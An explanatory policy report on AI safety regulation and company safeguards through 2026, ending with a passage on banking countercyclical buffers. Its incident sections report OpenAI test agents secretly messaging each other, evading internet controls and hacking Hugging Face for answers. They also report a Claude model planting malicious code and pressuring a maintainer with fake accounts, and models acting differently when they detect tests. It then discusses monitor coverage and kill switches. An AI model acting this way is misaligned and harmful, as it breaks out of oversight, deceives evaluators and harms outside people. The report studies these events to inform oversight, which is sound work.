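California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because Congress is unlikely to act soon.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
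|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
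| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The audits in Illinois are the first that any US law has required of AI developers, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Large developers also pay the state's costs of running the law, which may make enforcement less vulnerable to budget cuts in years without serious incidents.

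These rules would have affected some of the disputes over companies' frameworks. Illinois will be able to fine a developer that breaks its own framework, as critics accused xAI of doing. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under that requirement, Google DeepMind would have had to explain changes that Stelling and colleagues found it had not clearly justified.

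The law makes it easier to see when a company actively loosens its thresholds, but it does not forbid this or set how strict those thresholds must be. A developer could double the level of danger at which it acts, publish a reason and then pass its next audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.03 percent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million, 100 times as much.

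Earlier versions of these laws were often stricter. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, then lowered them to $1 million and $3 million after negotiations with the governor. Most of the duties had also not yet taken effect by July 2026, when only California's law was in force. Legislators can postpone a duty shortly before it applies, as the EU had just done.

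### Money and staff for testing

A government can also reduce its oversight by underfunding the people who test models. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, from a website about research grants, gives CAISI's operating budget as $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at $15 million and considers that far too small for CAISI's tasks. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, estimates that it needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

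If the budget stayed at $10 million while the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to five, the money available per developer fell from $5 million to $2 million, which would be passive erosion. CAISI has other work too, so the real sums are smaller. Newer models also have more dangerous abilities to test.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the head of NIST took over temporarily after Chris Fall left. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes officials with different views of AI regulation competing to influence policy. It argues that establishing CAISI in law would make the agency harder for a hostile administration to abolish and could help it attract staff.

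The EU AI Office grew during the quiet period, although it took about two years to reach its planned size:

- In May 2024, the Commission planned for 140 staff, according to Eunews (2024).
- By mid-2025, it had more than 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.
- Later figures in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it above 125, but without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.
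- In June 2026, it had more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Many of these people promote research and the use of AI. Politis reports that the two units responsible for regulation and for the risks of the most advanced models had 71 staff between them, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, bringing the total to about 111. Lawfare cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

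In 2023, Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in start-up funding, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and focused its work on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

None of these figures shows how many models each body tested or how much time it spent on each, so even a large increase in staff is hard to interpret. The AI Office's staff grew by roughly 40 percent between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If the work of testing models doubled over that year, because there were more models and each could do more, the same task would get about 30 percent less staff time.

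### Reasons for easing the rules

Officials said most of these decisions would help their economies grow or compete. CIO Dive reports that when Trump announced his AI policies in July 2025, his adviser David Sacks said the United States wanted to win a global competition. A statement from the EU's Council of national governments, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the postponement of the high-risk rules as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

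| Decision | Main reasons that officials gave |
|---|---|
| Revoking the 2023 US order | Burdensome rules stifle innovation |
| Renaming the US AI Safety Institute | American dominance of AI standards |
| Cutting federal AI rules under the July 2025 plan | Winning the global AI race |
| Challenging state AI laws | Differing state rules burden companies and make it harder to compete |
| Shortening the review period in the June 2026 order | American competitiveness |
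| Postponing the EU's high-risk rules | Late technical standards, missing national authorities, cost, legal certainty and competitiveness |
| Moving the summits away from safety | Economic opportunity |

The stated reasons for all seven decisions include growth or competition, and for two they include legal simplicity. None of the stated reasons is the lack of an AI disaster. This count covers only official texts and a few prominent statements, so a search of speeches and parliamentary debates might find exceptions.

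The absence of a disaster may still have influenced these decisions without anyone mentioning it. Calling a rule "overly burdensome" implies that its burden outweighs its benefit, and the benefit of a rule against disasters seems smaller when none has happened. EU legislators made a similar judgement in their regulation. They wanted to ease compliance without reducing protection, and concluded that the extra cost of keeping the August 2026 date was not justified. They would have found this much harder to argue a month after a faulty AI system had killed hospital patients.

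A simpler explanation for the European delay, however, is the EU's broader effort to simplify regulation. The Council's statement lists the delay among ten simplification packages, which also cover agriculture, chemicals, cars and defence. EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, after two reports on Europe's economic weakness. Companies in industries with very different safety records were receiving similar relief, so the EU might well have eased the AI Act even if AI had caused more harm.

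### Do governments need a disaster before they act?

California, New York and Illinois tightened their AI rules while the federal government loosened its own, although all four had seen the same public record of AI incidents. The strictest of the three state laws also came last, and the opposite order would have been more likely if longer periods without a disaster led to more loosening. These facts do not fit the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which no disaster means weaker rules.

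Political change explains the American repeal better than the absence of a disaster does. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on the day he took office, when the period without a disaster was essentially as long as it had been at the end of Biden's term. Federal easing may have encouraged the states to act. The Daily Herald quotes the Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, complaining before he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

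Legislators can also act on a danger they expect. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the law's sponsor, told Illinois Senate Democrats that it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Similarly, the White House changed course in 2026, and Anthropic restricted Mythos, after demonstrations of what models could do to software.

The evidence better fits a weaker hypothesis, that a lack of serious incidents affects how demanding new rules are more than whether governments pass them. The new American rules mostly require companies to disclose their practices, the fines are low, and federal review is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which suggests that the company did not expect the law to constrain it severely. Lobbying alone could have produced the same result. But the clearest new prohibition, the EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images without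 consent, followed harm the public had seen.

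## What did the incidents of mid-2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real outside targets during two tests, one at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute. The months since have given the first chance to test whether incidents restore safety margins, which is the other half of the hypothesis. OpenAI clearly tightened its protections afterwards. It is harder to say how much of that the incidents caused, because OpenAI also found within weeks that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

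### What happened, and what harm it did

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found a way to message each other, got onto the internet despite controls meant to stop them, and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

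About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation for which three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days.

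The agents took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. It found no effect on its own customers' data. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

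OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know the significance of what the team had seen, so they repaired the service and let the tests resume. Barkett and colleagues would call this gap in the leaders' knowledge structural secrecy. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

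In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no safeguards against hacking. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test, so they might behave worse outside one.

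Both incidents fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that California and New York use to define a catastrophe. They are borderline cases of a serious incident, because whether either came close to causing large harm is a matter of judgement. OpenAI took the more alarming view of its own incident, calling it a "warning shot". In the research on near misses, people who saw an event as a warning took more precautions.

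### What OpenAI tightened

OpenAI had been monitoring the activities it considered riskiest, including its most advanced training runs and staff use of its best models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company did not monitor the model behind most of the attack because it had underestimated that model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI had cut its monitoring. The gap looks like passive erosion, in which coverage that was adequate for weaker models became inadequate for stronger ones.

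Gaps in a monitor's coverage can matter more than its quality. If a monitor catches 90 percent of escapes in the runs it covers, but covers only 60 percent of runs, it catches 54 percent of escapes overall. Perfecting the monitor would raise that to 60 percent, while extending it to every run would raise it to 90 percent.

OpenAI made these changes between July and November:

- **July:** It stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.
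- **August:** It announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold and gave no date for starting it. Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **September:** It paused training and testing of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, after another model got limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October.
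- **October:** It ended live internet access during the training of frontier models, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The new monitoring is ongoing, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If 40 percent of a company's computing power goes to monitored activity, the monitoring adds 8 percent to the total. That is still enough for managers to notice when they look for savings.

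The September breach gave the new monitoring its first known test. An agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. This was far better than in July, though the two events differed in scale. But stopping the run was slow. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert belonged in that class, they missed the deadline by a wide margin.

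By November, OpenAI had a system that it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If the system itself fails, the output of frontier research models also stops. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the company's account of its safeguards, published on 18 November. OpenAI now monitors all internal tool use by its models, and automatically pauses a research run if a model reaches the internet. Models must pass one safety review before employees can use them outside the research environment, and another before public release.

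OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra involved a different safety margin, because the company gave up a planned product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its product line by only weeks.

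OpenAI also promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and the company was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. The revision could loosen the Preparedness Framework as well as tighten it. Whether it keeps or changes the promise to halt at the Critical level and the exception for careless rivals will matter more than the new document's length.

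### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published two essays arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. In the first, published in September, he gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

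His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and could report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work. They could see much more than METR's team did in six days at OpenAI, including how a company trains its models and how the finished models behave.

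The November essay went further, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

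The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and can do no useful research on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 10 percent, and a 90-day wait by 43 percent. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But a fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. If AI research cut the cycle to 30 days, the same 14-day wait would slow the company by 32 percent.

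Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Critics doubt that this is enough. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards self-improving AI. The critics object partly because Anthropic itself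 chose the length of the wait and can shorten or abandon it.

### How governments responded

Governments did less than companies, at least in binding law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed Amodei's first essay. By his account, the White House advocated steps in it similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also welcomed the Accord's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Advocating measures rather than requiring them is consistent with the voluntary approach of the June executive order. At the end of November, Lotz still described the states as the leaders in AI regulation, and Amodei was asking for a federal law that would set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

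US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The incident therefore cannot have prompted the draft, though it may have helped the sponsors win attention for it. This fits Birkland's finding that a dramatic event has more effect when someone is ready to use it.

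The bill's reporting requirement also would not have covered the incident the bill cites. Developers would have to report certain dangerous events only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a structured test.

EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California was instead suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped their testing environments, and wanted a court to order safeguards. A court order would be harder for the company to relax than its own policy. The suit could also discourage other developers from publishing their near misses, since disclosure may expose them to similar claims.

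OpenAI itself has asked for regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the incident to argue for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. By December, the company had proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. It left open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

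### Separating the causes

At least four things changed within a few weeks: agents attacked outside targets, models became much more capable, public alarm grew, and companies' commercial interests shifted. There were too few companies and too little time to estimate the effect of each change statistically. But the date, scope and content of a measure can help rule out some explanations. For example, a measure that began before 7 August, when OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking, is unlikely to be a response to that finding. One that applies only to Astra is unlikely to be mainly a response to an attack that did not involve Astra.

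| Measure | Best-supported cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs with code or internet tools | Incident | It did so immediately after the attack, more than two weeks before its finding about Astra |
| OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools | Incident | This closes the gap behind the attack, and covers models weaker than Astra |
| OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools | Jump in capability | It added this rule after its finding of 7 August, for Astra alone |
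| OpenAI pauses training and holds back its largest run | Both | It cites both, and its framework already required a halt at the Critical level |
| OpenAI ends live internet access in training | Incidents | It followed a second escape, in September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of its own tests | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Both | Amodei gives both as reasons for his plan |
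| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Jump in capability | The wait is meant to slow AI that improves AI, which was not the problem in July |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Expected capability | The company wants better security and alignment first, and denies that an incident prompted the delay |

The incident best explains OpenAI's most specific repairs. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made the work more urgent. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the changes as already planned, but it also had strong evidence of a capability jump. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

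The two causes also overlap. Weaker agents could not have broken into Hugging Face, so the incident was evidence of what OpenAI's models could do. Companies that tighten safeguards in response are learning from that evidence as well as reacting with alarm. A company that had tested the same abilities without an escape might have reached some of the same conclusions, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos in April. But it probably would not have discovered the gap in its monitoring, or felt the same need to close it within weeks.

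The incidents had less influence on Anthropic's measures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development in June, before either incident. By November, Amodei considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and argued for slowing down instead. The Hugging Face incident may have affected the timing of his specific commitments, but he was already worried about AI that improves itself.

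Public pressure best explains the companies' sudden willingness to discuss slowing down together. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the change of tone to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about escaped agents. Much of this pressure came from the incident too. Public pressure explains talk and publications better than technical changes that few members of the public would notice, such as monitoring more training runs.

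Commercial incentives worked both for and against caution. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so delaying another model may have cost it less than usual. But the shortage also made extra monitoring more expensive, and OpenAI went ahead with that anyway. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced its delay, which suggests that investors did not expect caution to ruin the company, although one morning's price is weak evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's earlier investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI.

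Commercial interest may also explain why both companies want rules for everyone. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, the same reason companies gave for weakening their promises in the calm years. Yet both companies accepted delays even though they still faced competition in August 2026. Companies can therefore tighten safety measures under competitive pressure, at least for a time and while their main rivals are also slowing down.

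### Why it is too soon to see any fading

About four and a half months passed between OpenAI's first disclosure and early December. After a flood, flood insurance coverage took about nine years to fall back to its earlier level. If the tightening of AI protections faded steadily over nine years, only about 4 percent of it would be gone by early December. Even if it all disappeared within two years, the loss so far would be about 19 percent, which outsiders who rely on companies' own descriptions could easily miss.

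These months were also eventful. The September escape, OpenAI's shelved model and California's lawsuit all kept managers' attention on safety. Researchers need a quiet period to test whether protection fades when nothing goes wrong. They will also have to exclude measures that companies always meant to be temporary. For example, if a company repaired its systems during a two-week pause, ending the pause is not a sign that the company has forgotten the risk.

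Some of the changes should last longer than others. Once OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems without a connection to the internet, keeping them that way takes little effort, much like the shuttle's redesigned joint. Monitoring uses computing power every day, and a voluntary wait delays research after every new frontier model. If the hypothesis is right, these recurring costs are where the tightening will fade first. The most useful things to track are:

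- **Monitoring coverage.** OpenAI now covers all internal use with tools. Exemptions for work that it considers low-risk would recreate the gap of July 2026.
- **Monitoring cost.** A fall from 20 percent could mean better software or less checking. To tell which, outsiders need to know how many planted test attacks the monitors catch.
- **Time to stop a run.** A 35-second switch helps only if staff use it promptly. The delay in September was two and a half hours.
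- **OpenAI's revised framework.** The signs of loosening would be a weaker promise to halt at the Critical level or a wider exception for careless rivals.
- **Anthropic's wait.** The company could extend it towards 60 days, keep it at 14, or make exceptions when a rival gets close. Its decision in January about the training delay will be an early indication.
- **Access for outsiders.** Embedded evaluators are a weaker check if a company limits what they can see or publish.
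- **Incident records.** The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and investigate the worst. A fall in reports is reassuring only if the company is still looking as hard.
- **Other developers.** eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during tests. If companies with no such case of their own tightened as well, the lesson spread. If they did not, each company may need its own scare.

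## Have countercyclical buffers and automatic stabilisers worked?

Countercyclical buffers and automatic stabilisers have generally helped where they were in place. But most countries had no buffer to release when they needed one in 2020, and some stabilisers have switched on too late or off too early. Banks take more risk in calm times, and their regulators often let them, so financial officials have looked for rules that build up protection while nothing is going wrong. The best known is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that regulators can make banks hold in credit booms and release in downturns. Automatic stabilisers are rules, such as unemployment insurance, that change government spending when conditions change, without a new decision. Both tools could be relevant to AI safety because OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their protections in 2026 through decisions that they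 can reverse.

### How the buffer works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, created the buffer in 2010 in response to the global financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives each country's regulator a starting figure in three steps:

1. Add up all lending to households and non-financial businesses, including bonds and loans from abroad, and divide it by GDP.
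2. Subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap.
3. Convert the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5 percent if the gap is 10 points or more.

Between those two points, the buffer rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2)/8.

Suppose a country's GDP is $1 trillion and its households and businesses owe $1.56 trillion, or 156 percent of GDP. If the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 2.5 × 4/8, or 1.25 percent. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $2.5 billion of capital. As BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* explains, a bank that falls short faces limits on payouts such as dividends, but not on its operations.

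Regulators calculate the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a smooth line through past data. Economists who study business cycles usually set its smoothing parameter to 1,600 for quarterly data. Because credit booms build over many years, the Basel guide uses 400,000, which makes the trend move much more slowly.

The committee chose the gap after comparing it with other warning signs, including bank losses. Low losses were a poor guide to when banks should build capital. Banks lose little money in any good year, whether the expansion is mild or a dangerous boom, so a rule based on low losses would demand very high buffers early in every expansion. House and share prices were better indicators of a boom, but they tended to fall back towards their trends well before banks got into trouble, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer too soon.

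Regulators can set a buffer above or below the guide. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

A buffer would do less good if foreign banks could ignore it and take over the lending, so regulators apply each other's buffers, an arrangement called reciprocity. Each bank's buffer is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. A bank with 70 percent of its lending at home, where the rate is zero, and 30 percent in a country with a 2 percent rate needs a buffer of 0.6 percent. Its home regulator can apply a higher rate to the foreign loans, but not a lower one. Reciprocity covers rates only up to 2.5 percent, so a country that sets a higher rate cannot count on others to apply the excess.

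### Spain's dynamic provisioning

Spain had introduced a similar rule ten years earlier, in 2000. The rule, called dynamic provisioning, required banks to set money aside in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. As a simplified example, suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and loses 1 percent of them in an average year. In a boom year it loses only €0.3 billion but still deducts €1 billion from its profits, and the remaining €0.7 billion goes into a reserve. After five such years the reserve holds €3.5 billion. If the bank then loses €2.5 billion in a bad year, it can take €1.5 billion from the reserve and deduct only €1 billion from its profits, the same as in an average year.

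Because the rule affected some banks more than others, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) could measure its effects in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*. They found that in the crisis, each extra percentage point of buffer increased the credit that firms received by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

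Building the reserve did little harm. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025) notes that the provisions reduced the supply of credit only temporarily before the crisis, because firms could borrow from less affected banks. This protected the firms but limited how far the rule could restrain the boom.

The reserve was also too small for the crash that followed. Banks eventually used it up, and Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to recapitalise them. Dynamic provisioning is good evidence that protection built up in calm years helps in bad ones, but a countercyclical rule can work as intended and still provide too little protection.

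### The releases of 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first broad test of the Basel buffer. Miettinen and Nier found that about 85 jurisdictions had introduced a framework for the buffer since 2016, but only 17 countries had a positive rate when the pandemic began. Including increases that regulators had already announced, the rates ranged from 0.25 percent in Germany to 2.5 percent in Norway and Sweden. Most of these countries released the whole buffer, and six kept part of it.

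A release can help only if banks use the capital it frees. Banks are reluctant to run down capital that regulators still require, even when the rules allow it. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) cites several studies of the pandemic in which banks close to their requirements increased lending less than banks with capital to spare. It also finds signs that investors view banks with little spare capital less favourably.

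Removing a requirement avoids much of this problem. Suppose a bank must hold capital worth 10.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, wants to stay a point above that, and currently has 11 percent. It has to shrink those assets by about 4 percent to reach its target of 11.5 percent. If the regulator cuts the requirement by one point, the target falls to 10.5 percent, and the bank can instead expand its assets by almost 5 percent.

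Miettinen and Nier cite studies from Hong Kong and the euro area in which releases supported lending, especially by banks with little capital to spare. A British study found that banks that received more relief were more likely to keep up their riskier lending. It also found that the release supported new mortgages, which the government's other pandemic schemes did not cover, so those schemes cannot easily explain the result. Older evidence comes from Slovenia, which lowered its banks' capital requirements by almost one percentage point on average around the time of the 2008 crisis. Firms then received 11 percent more credit from a bank for each extra percentage point of spare capital the release had given it.

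The pandemic was an unusual test, however. Governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes, central banks eased monetary policy, and many regulators restricted dividends, so banks lost far less than they might have. Using its own data from banks around the world, the Basel Committee found that cuts in capital requirements as a whole supported lending. The evidence for releases of the countercyclical buffer was weaker, perhaps because so few countries had one to release.

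For a buffer release to work, banks also have to believe that the regulator will not soon raise the requirement again. In the euro area, releases worked better when regulators convinced banks of this.

### Why most buffers were empty

The credit-to-GDP gap helped keep buffers at zero. After a boom, the trend can keep rising for years while lending falls. Suppose a country's credit rises from 100 to 180 percent of GDP and then falls to 150, while its trend reaches 170. The gap is now −20 points. If the trend stays there, credit must rise by more than 22 points before the guide indicates any buffer. Many countries were in a similar position for most of the 2010s, and some policymakers felt they could not act while the gap was so negative. Any threshold that regulators define relative to past levels can shift in this way.

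In a recession, the gap can be wrong in the opposite direction. Repullo and Saurina argue in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* that following the guide mechanically would tend to lower capital requirements when GDP grows quickly and raise them when it grows slowly. Suppose credit is 150 percent of GDP and the gap is 2 points, so the buffer is zero. If GDP falls by 5 percent while credit and the trend stay the same, the ratio rises to almost 158 percent and the gap to 9.9 points. The guide would then indicate a buffer of nearly 2.5 percent during a recession. The Basel Committee warned regulators not to follow the guide in such cases.

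The indicated buffer also depends on the measure of credit and the type of filter, according to *Credit Cycles and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2018), a report from the Asian central banks' research centre SEACEN. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. Regulators seem to trust it less. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities followed neither the Basel guide nor the other indicators that the EU's systemic risk board recommends.

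Raising the buffer in a boom would be politically difficult even with a better indicator, because it imposes a visible cost on banks to prevent losses that nobody can yet see. Miettinen and Nier note that banks and politicians may object, and that the standard framework seems to require officials to prove that credit is excessive before they act.

The United States has never raised its buffer. The Federal Reserve left it at zero in October 2016 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Leaves Countercyclical Capital Buffer at Zero*, 2016). In March 2019, when unemployment was below 4 percent and the economy had been growing for almost ten years, the Fed's board voted 4–1 to keep it there (RegReport, *Fed Board votes to keep countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 0%*, 2019). The Fed kept it at zero again in December 2020 (RegReport, *Fed keeps big banks’ capital buffer (CCyB) requirement at 0%*, 2020).

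The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (June 2026) still has no countercyclical part. It lists a minimum of 4.5 percent for every bank, a buffer based on stress tests, and a surcharge for the most important banks. For Bank of America these are 4.5, 2.5 and 3 percent, a total requirement of 10 percent.

Banks may also build capital in good times if they expect to bear their own losses. *Countercyclical Capital Buffers* compares the most connected US banks before the Great Depression and before the 2008 crisis. In the earlier boom, the banks did not expect bailouts, and regulation encouraged them to accumulate capital. Before 2008, they expected bailouts and kept their capital close to the legal minimum.

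### A buffer for ordinary times

Regulators have responded to the empty buffers of 2020 by changing the default. With a "positive neutral" buffer, they hold the rate above zero in ordinary times, when risks are neither unusually high nor unusually low. The Basel Committee has supported this as a voluntary option since 2022. Miettinen and Nier describe four phases:

1. In ordinary times, regulators raise the buffer to its neutral rate, such as 2 percent, once banks are profitable enough to build it from their earnings.
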